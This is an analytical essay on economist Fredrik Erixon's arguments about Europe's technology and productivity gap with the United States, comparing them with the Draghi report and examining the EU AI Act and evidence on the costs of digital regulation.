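# Fredrik Erixon on Europe's technology gap, the Draghi report and the AI Act

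## Erixon, the Draghi report and the AI Act

Fredrik Erixon is a Swedish economist who directs the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a free-market think tank in Brussels. He writes about trade, productivity and regulation, and has criticised the European Union's regulation of digital technology for several years. He argues that Europe trails the United States and China because it invests too little in software and digital services, adopts new technology slowly and regulates it heavily. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, gave a better-known diagnosis of the same problem in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually called the Draghi report. Both men criticise the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses and takes effect in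 stages.

### Erixon and ECIPE

Erixon began his career as an economist in the Swedish prime minister's office and later worked for the World Bank and as an emerging-markets analyst for JP Morgan. According to Advocata's *Fredrik Erixon*, a short biography, he also advised the British government and was chief economist of Timbro, a Swedish think tank. Epicenter's *Key people* summarises Timbro's mission as promoting free markets, free enterprise and individual liberty. In 2006 Erixon and Razeen Sally, a professor, founded ECIPE, which has a similar outlook and a particular interest in free trade. ECIPE had 16 staff in 2025, according to On Think Tanks' *European Centre on the International Political Economy*, a directory entry. The same entry lists Matthias Bauer as ECIPE's leader from 2023 to 2025, so Erixon may now share the post of director.

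His best-known book is *The Innovation Illusion* (2016), written with Björn Weigel. Erixon and Weigel argue that Western economies have become worse at turning inventions into products that upset existing markets, despite all the talk of disruptive technology. They blame dispersed institutional ownership of companies, cautious managers, a form of globalisation that favours large multinationals, and dense regulation.

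Technology companies help to pay for ECIPE's work on digital policy. *After the DMA, the DSA and the New AI regulation* (Erixon, Guinea and colleagues, 2022) discloses in a footnote funding from several firms "with an interest in digital regulations" and names Amazon, Bertelsmann, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Rakuten, SAP and Siemens. The footnote gives no amounts, and its wording does not rule out other donors.

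Google's European arm also supported a 2020 ECIPE study of rules for online platforms, *Economic Costs of Ex ante Regulations*. In it, Lee-Makiyama and Gopalakrishnan estimated that such rules would cost the EU about €85 billion in GDP. They measured productivity in telecoms after a change in EU rules in 2015, assumed that similar rules would do similar damage to online services, and fed the loss into a model of world trade. The result therefore depends heavily on how closely platforms resemble telecoms. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, by researchers who campaign against the influence of large technology companies, describes the study as part of a wider Google lobbying effort and reports that a former chief competition economist of the Commission quickly debunked its claims.

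SOMO's more careful argument is that companies choose to fund think tanks whose analysis mostly suits them, though the think tanks may believe everything they publish. If that is right, the funding helps to explain why such estimates are so common in Brussels, but it is poor evidence that any particular estimate is wrong. Erixon worked for a free-market institute before ECIPE existed, so his outlook is unlikely to have come from ECIPE's donors.

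### The Draghi report

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Draghi for the report, and he published it on 9 September 2024. He starts with Europe's slow growth. The gap between EU and US output, at 2015 prices, widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Part of this reflects faster population growth in America and differences in price levels. The gap in output per head, adjusted for prices, grew much less, from 31% to 34%. Draghi attributes about 70% of that gap to lower productivity. European output per hour worked rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%.

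He sees digital technology as the main cause of the divergence. Europe produced few large internet companies, and its other firms were slow to adopt digital tools. To show how much the technology sector matters, Draghi compares productivity growth in the United States and ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Excluding the main information and communication industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the ten EU countries. Growth in the EU as a whole was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher than in those ten countries, so he treats the remaining difference as close to zero.

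He concedes that leaving out the technology sector may understate what digital technology did for the American economy. American finance and professional services also became more productive, in good part because they adopted digital tools, and the statistics record those gains outside the technology sector.

The United States has a large lead in AI. Around 70% of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) have come from the United States since 2017. American companies attract 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Three American firms hold over 65% of the cloud computing market, in Europe as well as worldwide, while the largest European provider has 2% of the EU market. The 70% figure counts models but doesn't measure how good they are or how much European firms use them, and Draghi regards the use of AI in industry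 as critical to higher productivity. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

Regulation is only one of the causes Draghi lists. The mix of industries in Europe has changed little in two decades. Carmakers still dominate the top research spenders, whereas in America software and then digital companies took over. Europe's universities and research institutes commercialise only about a third of their patented inventions. National rules divide the single market, so a young company often finds it easier to grow in the United States. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi attributes Europe's shortage of venture capital partly to weaker growth prospects, which lead companies to seek less funding.

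Erixon cites around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. The count of regulators comes from Cullen International (2024) and includes agencies in all the member states. That is about ten per country, and every country would need some of them, such as a telecoms authority, even under light rules. The count is therefore better evidence that regulation is fragmented than that it is strict. Similarly, the number of laws doesn't measure their cost.

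Draghi complains more specifically that many EU laws dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks. Large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in Europe at all. His example is the AI Act, which places extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set amount of computing power. He notes that some leading models had already passed that threshold. The passage contains no estimate of what the requirements cost, and he did not call for a pause in part of the Act until 2025. He also criticises how unevenly member states apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

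Draghi writes that the EU needs at least €750–800 billion of additional investment a year to meet its goals, or 4.4–4.7% of its 2023 GDP. The Marshall Plan, by comparison, amounted to 1–2% of GDP. The sum covers decarbonisation and defence as well as digital technology. Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe, and Draghi doubts that they would finance an increase of this size without public support. In simulations by the Commission and the International Monetary Fund, raising investment by about 5% of GDP increased output by around 6% within 15 years.

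Many of Draghi's proposals would reduce or simplify regulation. He wants a Commission vice-president for simplification, a review of all existing EU rules at the start of each Commission's term, and one common method for calculating what new laws cost. He also wants the Commission to carry out its promised 25% cut in reporting obligations and aim for up to 50% for smaller firms. He would exempt small companies from digital rules that only large ones can comply with. He would also let a start-up register as an "Innovative European Company" and work under one set of corporate and insolvency rules across the EU.

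Other proposals amount to industrial policy. Draghi would double the EU's research programme to €200 billion over seven years, if governments reform it first, and would turn part of it into an agency for high-risk projects modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. He would expand the EU's public supercomputers and let AI start-ups use them, possibly in return for shares in the companies. Firms in ten strategic sectors would get money to develop AI and exemptions from some competition rules so that they could pool data. He also proposes regular joint EU borrowing to fund common projects.

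Draghi says that support should go to sectors rather than chosen companies, and he warns against defending "national champions". He also thinks it is too late to create systematic challengers to the big American cloud providers. Since his report, the EU has begun to simplify its digital laws. But Marcelin (2025) cautions in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that simplification may not be enough to boost innovation.

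### How the AI Act works

EU legislators spent years adding digital rules before they turned to AI. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, sets rules of conduct for the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", so that smaller ones can enter the market and compete. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, calls the approach behind these laws precautionary, in that they limit companies before harm emerges, whereas American regulators tend to wait for evidence of harm.

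In the AI Act, precaution takes the form of a ranking of uses. Officials distinguish four levels of risk in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law. Most AI systems pose little or no risk and attract few or no new duties. At the other end are practices that the law forbids, several of them with exceptions. Legislators have since added a ninth, which covers AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual or intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The original eight are:

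- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places

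The AI Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assessing people for credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

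The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure. Before putting it on the market, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements, in some cases with an outside body. An employer or bank that uses the system has lighter duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent staff to supervise it.

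The transparency duties in Article 50 apply to a wider set of systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots. The chapter was added late. According to SOMO, policymakers realised after ChatGPT arrived in 2022 that the draft law did not cover such models. All GPAI providers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, though most open-source models are exempt from these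 two duties.

Further duties apply above the computing threshold that Draghi criticised. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Because the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, a provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

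The AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Under the original timetable, most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were to take effect last, and legislators have since changed some of the dates.

| Original date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
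| 2 February 2025 | Bans; a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products; deadline for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |

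## How Erixon explains the gap, and where he differs from Draghi

### Technology rather than industry

By early 2026 much of the debate in Brussels was about manufacturing: "Made in Europe" rules, state aid for large industrial firms, and a proposal to raise industry's share of the economy. Erixon and Guinea (2026) reply in *Europe's competitiveness problem is a technology problem* that Europe "doesn't have an industry problem, it has a technology problem". They accept that high energy costs hurt some manufacturers. But much of the productivity growth of recent years came from information technology and large digital services, where Europe is weak, and they don't think Europe can catch up by favouring its older industries.

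*Keeping Up with the US*, a May 2024 policy brief by Erixon, Guinea and du Roy, gives four reasons why Europe's output per hour has fallen behind America's since the 1990s. The EU spends less on research and invests less in intangible assets such as software, data and staff training. Its workers and capital move more slowly from weak firms to productive ones. Since 2016 the EU has also attracted less foreign direct investment than the United States.

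American spending on research and development was 77% above the EU's in 2021, up from almost 40% in 1991. This comparison adjusts for price differences but uses total spending, so it partly reflects the size of the American economy. The EU spends 2.2% of GDP on research and development and the United States 3.6%, according to Dugo (2025), in *The Draghi Report Turns One Today*. Erixon and colleagues count slightly more than nine researchers per thousand workers in both economies, so Europe isn't short of researchers.

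Erixon and Guinea put most weight on what companies research. In 2023 services accounted for 15.3% of corporate research spending in the EU and 43.5% in the United States, with the rest going to industry. Software alone accounted for barely 6% in the EU and over 34% in the United States.

Comparing equal totals understates the difference, because Erixon and Guinea find that the two economies do roughly the same amount of industrial research for their size. If American companies also spent €84.70 on industry, their total would be about €150, with about €65 going to services, more than four times the European amount. The statistics probably classify a carmaker's software work as industrial research, so Europe may do somewhat more software research than they show, but this could hardly close a gap of that size.

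Erixon's slogan is still too simple. His *Six Months into the Second von der Leyen Commission* reports that output per hour rose by 6.7% in the United States and 0.9% in the euro area between late 2019 and mid-2024, and finds large gaps in industry as well as in market services. He could answer that factories that are slow to adopt digital tools also fall behind. In that case, Europe does have an industry problem, and technology is part of the cause.

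For AI, Erixon and Guinea compare over $110 billion of private investment in the United States in 2024 with $13 billion in "the EU's top-performing member states". The American figure covers the whole country, whereas the European one leaves out the other member states, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures, for a Europe that appears to include the United Kingdom:

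| | Private AI investment in 2025 | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 160% |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | 7% |
| China | $12.4 billion | 32% |

These growth rates imply that the United States invested less than six times as much as Europe in 2024 and almost 14 times as much in 2025. A few very large deals explain part of the increase. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, nearly twice the European total for the year.

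Private investment is a poor measure of China's position in AI. Chinese companies raised less than European ones, yet Erixon and Guinea consider Europe far behind China in AI models and computing capacity. The table excludes Chinese state funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

### The dispute over European champions

Draghi's diagnosis is much the same as Erixon's, but Erixon disagrees with him about the remedy. The disagreement predates the Draghi report. In a July 2024 brief, *A Strategy for a Competitive Europe*, Dugo and Erixon tried to predict what Draghi would propose from a speech he had given in April. In the speech, Draghi supported lighter regulation and easier financing for companies. He also accused the United States and China of no longer "playing by the rules" and wanted the EU to "shield our traditional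 industries from an unlevel global playing field". Dugo and Erixon concluded that industrial policy would be the core of his report.

They object most to "European champions", large firms that governments help grow to compete worldwide. They argue that relaxing EU competition rules for such firms will protect the companies that already dominate European markets. In their view, young, fast-growing companies have driven most of America's gains in productivity and jobs over the last two decades.

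Dugo and Erixon say that "all available evidence" supports this, but they cite only an article from the World Economic Forum. Erixon and colleagues cite better evidence, an OECD study in which young firms employed less than a fifth of the workforce but contributed more to job creation than old ones. However, that study is about jobs, while the point at issue is productivity.

Size also matters a good deal in cloud computing and AI. According to Erixon's own figures in *Ett starkare Europa kräver starkare ekonomier*, a Swedish report from May 2024, a dozen leading European companies with cloud businesses together spent about a quarter as much on research as Amazon did in 2022. A policy for young firms must therefore also help them become very large. Amazon's success is not an argument for subsidising Europe's incumbents, because Amazon was itself a start-up in the 1990s.

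Dugo and Erixon propose three alternatives to champions. The first is to do much more research. The EU would have to spend about €200 billion more a year to match the share of GDP that the United States spends on research. They add that more money won't be enough on its own, because Japan has spent around 3% of its GDP on research for three decades while its productivity stagnated. Europe's companies also concentrate their research in industries such as cars, whose technologies have fewer uses elsewhere. Dugo and Erixon therefore want to direct spending towards carefully chosen fields, especially high technology.

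This is closer to Draghi's position than they admit, because he too wants to support chosen sectors rather than chosen companies. It is also hard to reconcile with Erixon and colleagues' warning two months earlier against "targeting in advance which activities" should be more productive.

Their second proposal is to reform capital markets. Europeans save more than Americans but keep over 70% of household wealth in property, compared with less than 40% in the United States. EU pension funds hold assets worth barely more than 20% of GDP, and Dutch funds own almost 60% of those assets. Dugo and Erixon want pension funds to grow and to buy more shares, so that young companies can raise money at home. They point to Sweden, where pension funds invest heavily in domestic companies. Sweden has produced more billion-dollar start-ups per head than almost any other country.

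The third proposal is regulatory reform, with banking as the main example outside technology. Dugo and Erixon write that looser rules could give companies an extra €4.5 trillion of bank finance a year, which would be about a quarter of the EU's GDP. They take the estimate from a report that Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, wrote for the European Banking Federation, whose members would benefit from looser rules. They also describe the increase as a 30% rise in lending volumes, so the figure more likely refers to a one-time rise in the total stock of loans.

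Draghi's best argument for industrial policy is that other governments already practise it. If America and China subsidise a sector, an efficient European company may lose to a rival with more state support, and neither deregulation nor better capital markets would prevent that. Niclas Poitiers, an economist at Bruegel, accepts this argument for strategic sectors when Glucroft interviews him in *Unpacking the Draghi report* (2024). He places Draghi between economists who dislike state aid and politicians who want to back national companies. He adds that Europe needs more public money for now because it has so far failed to build the capital markets that could finance its goals privately.

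Because rich member states can outspend poor ones on subsidies, Draghi also wants more EU funding and strict control of national state aid. Dugo, writing without Erixon, doubts that subsidies would work much better at the EU level. Erixon's most specific evidence against subsidies is an International Monetary Fund estimate, which he and colleagues cite, that a European copy of America's Inflation Reduction Act would lower EU GDP by 0.6%. That law mainly subsidises clean energy and manufacturing, so the estimate is weak evidence about public funding for AI or research. China's progress in AI, with heavy state funding, is harder to reconcile with Erixon's view, although nobody knows how China would have done without that funding.

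The published Draghi report only partly confirmed what Dugo and Erixon had feared. Bruegel's *The Draghi report and competition policy* (2024) praises it for explaining why the EU must protect competition. But Flam's *Draghirapporten* (2024) points out that Draghi is open to some mergers that regulators would normally block, if the companies use breakthrough technology or would become more competitive worldwide. Silicon Continent's *What Draghi gets wrong* warns that such a policy would replace good rules with political discretion and invite cronyism. Dugo and Erixon had made much the same objection to champions.

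Erixon himself has written little about Draghi's proposals since they appeared. In his *Six Months* article, about six months into the new Commission's term, he endorsed Draghi's diagnosis, said many economists had long shared it, and complained that the Commission had achieved "close to zero" in response. He didn't assess Draghi's plans for industrial policy, though his own list of reforms included cutting cash subsidies to business. Readers therefore have to infer his objections to those plans from the 2024 brief and from later remarks like the one on subsidies.

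Erixon doesn't reject industrial policy altogether. In an older article, *Time for a New Industrial Policy*, he wrote that some opportunities and problems in Europe justified a stronger industrial policy. He also co-wrote a study, *Industripolitiska strategier*, with Dugo and Guinea for IKEM, a Swedish industry body. In its foreword, two IKEM executives attribute successful industrial policy in countries such as South Korea and Ireland to clear goals, research and skilled workers.

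### Diffusion and the Nordic countries

Erixon's main alternative to industrial policy for AI is diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and organisations. In *Boosting the Use of AI in Europe*, he writes that European policymakers are captivated by "regulation", which they expect to bring economic benefits as well as safety, and by "sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign technology. He finds both useful to a degree but thinks it matters far more that European businesses and public bodies use AI, whoever makes it.

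This view seems at odds with his alarm about research spending, because if Europe can buy its technology from abroad, it is less obvious why it must match American research. In his Swedish report, Erixon answers that a country can raise productivity with technology from anywhere, but that countries with more research, patents and skilled workers tend to do it better. He believes this link has strengthened over time, as working at the technological frontier takes more resources than it used to.

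Some evidence supports separating use from invention. The United States leads the world in AI investment and model development but ranks only 24th in the use of generative AI, according to Stanford HAI. In the United States, 28.3% of the population uses it, compared with 61% in Singapore. SUERF's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*, a brief that draws on research by the European Investment Bank, concludes that Europe's strong industrial base and growing number of digital firms put it in a good position to gain from the spread of AI.

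Erixon's own evidence comes from the Nordic countries. Denmark and Finland lead the EU in AI adoption, and Sweden is above the average. The Nordic countries also do well on maps of data-services research, fast-growing firms and data suppliers. Denmark and Sweden produce more per hour worked than the United States. Finland produces less than either, but unlike most of Western Europe it has roughly kept its position relative to the United States since 1995.

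None of these countries has a large home market, and Erixon says only Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, counts as a global champion. He credits these countries' success to intensive use of technology, openness to trade, specialisation and a willingness to let new firms displace old ones. He also thinks they cooperate well around new ideas and that strong capital markets help them move money into new activities.

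The Nordic pattern supports his case against champions better than it supports his account of cause and effect. Stanford HAI finds that richer countries generally use generative AI more, so the Nordic countries may be adopting it quickly partly because they were already rich and highly digital. His productivity figures cover 1995 to 2023, so generative AI can hardly have affected them.

The comparison raises a further difficulty for Erixon, because rules that all these countries share can't by themselves explain why some do so much better than others. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are EU members, so the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act apply to them as they do to Italy or Spain. Most of the Nordic strengths Erixon lists, including skills, capital markets and the treatment of incumbent firms, are things that national governments control or influence. In his Swedish report he also found that Europe's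 lag was in the south and west, and that northern Europe had performed more like the United States.

EU digital laws could still be holding back every member state by a similar amount, which a comparison within the EU would miss. National authorities may also apply the same law differently, as Draghi complains they do with the GDPR. But the Nordic record shows that a country can match American productivity inside the EU, which suggests that the weaker member states could gain a great deal from national reforms even if the EU changed nothing.

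### The case for European models

A policy of diffusion works only if foreign suppliers keep selling. Most leading AI models are American, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access to them. It ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone on 12 June instead of trying to sort the users of a shared service by nationality. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

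The US government cited national security for the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. It lifted the order on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) calls the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

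The episode is strong evidence for supporters of European frontier models (those that rival the most capable in the world). A European hospital or manufacturer that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a decision no European government took part in. Diffusion increases this risk, since a country that uses AI more widely has more to lose when a supplier withdraws it. Draghi had already listed dependence among Europe's main problems, and nine months before the order he said in a speech that it had become more acute (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

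Erixon argued most fully against this kind of reasoning in the Swedish report in 2024. He conceded that Europe had been too dependent on Russian energy and that it relied on China for some sensitive goods, such as rare earths. But he estimated that such goods made up no more than a few per cent of imports from China, and he feared that a general retreat from trade would leave Europe poorer and less influential. He wanted Europe to rely instead on competitive companies and a network of allies.

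The June order came from the most important of those allies. Erixon had partly anticipated the problem. About a year earlier, his *Six Months* article listed among the risks to Europe that the United States would no longer be the ally it had been, including in the economy. He concluded that Europe must grow and innovate faster. That is reasonable long-term advice, but it doesn't protect a company whose AI supplier shuts down next month.

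Even so, the order doesn't prove that Europe should try to build a frontier model. The shutdown was short and affected American customers too. A European developer would have to compete with companies that raise more in one funding round than all of Europe's AI companies raise in a year. If its model were much worse, firms that had to use it would lose some of the productivity gains that Erixon hopes diffusion will bring.

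Firms can insure themselves more cheaply by designing their systems so that they can change suppliers, and governments can do so by making sure that critical services have a European fallback, even a less capable one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* similarly defines sovereignty as "leverage and choice" rather than ownership, and argues that Europe's large market and advanced manufacturing already give it bargaining power. Erixon could accept most of this, since he prefers to speak of "capabilities" instead of sovereignty. But a fallback costs money even when nobody needs it, and private firms are unlikely to pay for all of it, so he would have to accept more public spending on European AI than his case for diffusion implies.

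## Whether EU regulation causes the gap

### The endowments argument

Companies usually complain about the cost of the lawyers, audits and paperwork needed to comply with EU digital law. Erixon thinks these costs are the smaller part of the damage. In the 2022 paper on the DMA and the AI Act, he, Oscar Guinea, Erik van der Marel and Elena Sisto compare regulation to an import tariff, which does more harm by changing people's behaviour than through the duty they pay.

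Erixon and colleagues start from endowments, the resources an economy uses for production. Countries with plenty of land tended to specialise in farming, and countries with plenty of labour in manufacturing. In a digital economy the key endowments are data and digital skills. A law that restricts how companies collect or combine data makes data less useful, so companies have less reason to specialise in products that depend on it. They make other things or buy the digital parts from abroad. Over time this changes what a country trades, where companies invest and which firms grow.

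The DMA, for example, limits how gatekeepers combine data from different services. Erixon and colleagues expect this to make those services less useful, which would also hurt the companies that buy them. Small companies would lose more, because they depend on outside suppliers for data processing that large companies can often do themselves. They think the AI Act will also favour large companies, because a company that keeps its data, software and staff in one place runs fewer legal risks than one that works with many partners.

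The 2022 paper mainly examined how these costs would fall within Europe. Erixon and colleagues predicted that small, highly digital economies such as Sweden and Denmark would lose a lot, while large ones such as France and Germany would get some benefit as business shifted towards them. They accepted that the laws could do good, for instance by increasing trust in AI, but complained that the European Commission had counted only the direct costs of compliance.

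By November 2024 Erixon and Guinea were using the same model to explain Europe's gap with the United States. They argued that EU digital rules are part of the reason European companies invest less in software, data and computing equipment, and that low investment holds back productivity. They also reviewed the Commission's impact assessments. In the one for the AI Act, the Commission recognised that some companies might switch from high-risk to low-risk applications but didn't estimate how much investment this would displace.

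That is a fair criticism, although a missing estimate doesn't show that the cost is large. The lack of an estimate also weakens the case for repeal. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025) faults the Commission for cutting digital rules without a rigorous analysis of the effects.

Erixon also believes that the laws compound one another. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023) examine four laws that affect many of the same companies, services and data, and want the EU to assess such laws together. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise commissioned their report, *New regulations in Europe's digital economy*. For example, Erixon and Guinea say the DMA's requirement that platforms open their systems to other companies often conflicts with the GDPR's privacy rules and with cybersecurity law.

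Conflicts of this kind are a real burden, and assessing one law at a time would miss them. But if only the combined burden matters, Erixon's claim is harder to test, because it is difficult to say which law caused a particular loss or how much Europe would gain by repealing one.

### Evidence from the GDPR and the DMA

Erixon and Guinea rely on a study by Demirer and colleagues, who found that two years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. This is good evidence for the first step of the endowments argument, because the American firms give some idea of what European ones would have done without the GDPR.

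It is weaker evidence for the later steps. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so it was partly meant to reduce storage. Some of the data companies deleted may have been worth little to them, in which case their output would have fallen by much less than 26%.

Erixon and Guinea also cite Janßen and colleagues, who found that the number of new apps fell by half after the GDPR. That is probably a loss for users, but American developers must also follow the GDPR when they serve people in Europe, so the finding doesn't explain why European developers fell behind American ones. A third study they cite, by Chen and colleagues, found that the GDPR shifted the mix of companies towards older and larger ones, as Erixon and Guinea's model predicts.

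Other research suggests that markets partly adapt. Aridor, Che and Salz studied data from an intermediary serving many online travel agencies and travel search sites. After the GDPR, the intermediary could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could track the remaining ones for longer and they were worth more to advertisers, which offset some of the loss. None of these figures includes the value of privacy to the people who gained it.

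Erixon's statements about the DMA are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 Erixon and Guinea listed the DMA, the GDPR and the AI Act as the three laws that had done the most damage to Europe's digital endowments. A month later, in *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) called the DMA mostly a "nothingburger" that hadn't changed much, whichever outcome one measured, though he still thought it had imposed high costs on platforms and made some services worse. If the DMA has changed so little, it can hardly be a major cause of Europe's gap.

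Erixon's best reply is that regulation's worst effects are invisible. He borrows the 19th-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between "what is seen" and "what is not seen", and accuses EU officials of ignoring the second. Such losses, such as services that companies never launched in Europe, are possible, and officials should look for them. But Erixon needs evidence of their size before he can attribute much of the gap to them.

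### ECIPE's 1.3% estimate

ECIPE tried to estimate the cost of regulation in a July 2025 paper, *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*. Guinea, Sharma and colleagues report that a 10% increase in "the combined effect" of services restrictions and digital uptake is associated with a 1.3% fall in value added, which is the value of a sector's output minus what it buys from other firms. Erixon isn't one of the four authors, though two of them wrote the 2022 paper with him.

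They measure digital uptake by the share of companies that use six tools, including cloud computing, online advertising and electronic invoicing. They measure restrictions with an OECD index of barriers to trade in services, such as limits on foreign investment and on the movement of professionals. They multiply the two scores and compare the result with value added in about 8,800 observations of sectors in EU countries between 2014 and 2021. Their model controls for lasting differences between sectors in each country, and for shocks that hit a whole country or sector in one year.

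The measure is the product of two scores, so a 10% rise can come from tighter restrictions or from companies adopting more technology. The 1.3% therefore suggests that digital tools benefit a sector less when restrictions on services are heavy, rather than showing the loss from 10% more regulation.

Even this result is statistically weak. If there were no real association, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8% of the time, and economists usually want that figure below 5%. The equivalent result for labour productivity was weaker. Guinea and colleagues found a much stronger association in a second model, which multiplied restrictions by each sector's reliance on digital services. But the association reversed when they measured uptake in that model by electronic invoicing alone, with a third of the observations, so that heavier restrictions went with higher value added.

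The technical annex to ECIPE (2025), the full version of the brief, describes the estimates as correlations rather than causal relationships. The summary makes the stronger claim that "red tape is weighing down Europe's productivity engine". Causation could run the other way, since firms in a declining sector may persuade their government to protect them from competitors. A government that shields a sector may also neglect its training and infrastructure, in which case the estimated effect of the restrictions would include the effect of that neglect.

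The estimate barely covers EU digital law, which is a bigger problem for Erixon's purposes. The data end before the EU adopted the DMA or the AI Act. When Guinea and colleagues replaced the general index with the OECD's index of digital restrictions, they found no significant association with value added or productivity. They warn that this index may understate the burden, because laws like the DMA and the AI Act don't fit its categories.

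The method would also miss much of the effect of any EU law. If the GDPR harmed retailers equally in every member state, the model would attribute the harm to a bad year for retail. So the study neither rules out harm from EU digital laws nor provides evidence of it. Guinea and colleagues conclude that removing digital barriers will have "only limited impact" if the broader restrictions on services remain.

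### Companies that left

Erixon's evidence includes a tally of European AI companies that he says moved to other regions because of "AI overregulation". In April 2026 he wrote that he had kept the tally since spring 2024 and that it had reached 74 in March. After he mentioned it at an event, an audience member from the German tech industry asked around his own network of start-ups and reported that 136 had left in the previous 18 months because of the AI Act.

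Erixon specifies that these companies had moved entirely, not just registered abroad. But he doesn't name them, say what counts as an AI company or explain how he and his contact established why each one left. The second number covers a shorter period and only one person's network, yet it is almost twice as large as Erixon's tally for the whole of Europe. Either the tally missed many companies or the two men counted different things.

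He also gives no baseline for the numbers. Losing 74 companies would be serious if Europe had 500 AI companies, but much less so if it had 5,000. Readers would also need to know how many companies left before the AI Act and how many moved to Europe. Draghi's count of relocated headquarters shows that European start-ups were moving to the United States long before the Act.

Most of the AI Act didn't apply when these companies left. By March 2026 only the bans, the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and the duties for new general-purpose models had taken effect. The duties for high-risk systems, which are the heaviest for most start-ups, had not yet taken effect. Erixon admits this and calls the departures "quite a feat" for a law that wasn't yet fully in force.

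Companies can react to a law before it applies. A start-up that needs two years to develop a medical product has to plan for the rules that will apply when it is ready, and so do its investors. But moving abroad brings only partial relief, because the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is. To escape the Act, a start-up must also give up its European customers, at least for the products the Act regulates. Access to American capital and customers could also explain such a move, even without the Act.

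Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, told Bloomberg in April 2026 that the company would prioritize the United States and China in its AI investments if the EU didn't change its rules. According to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, he said that most of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden.

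That sentence is the reporter's paraphrase. Erixon presents a similar one as a direct quotation, but with "redirected" instead of The Star's "directed", which makes it sound as though Siemens is taking money out of Europe. Busch himself said that he couldn't explain to shareholders why he was investing "in an environment where I'm being held back".

Busch's complaint is plausible because it is narrow. He objects that the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products, treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add oversight where sector rules already exist. For instance, makers of engineering equipment must also follow the EU's Machinery Regulation.

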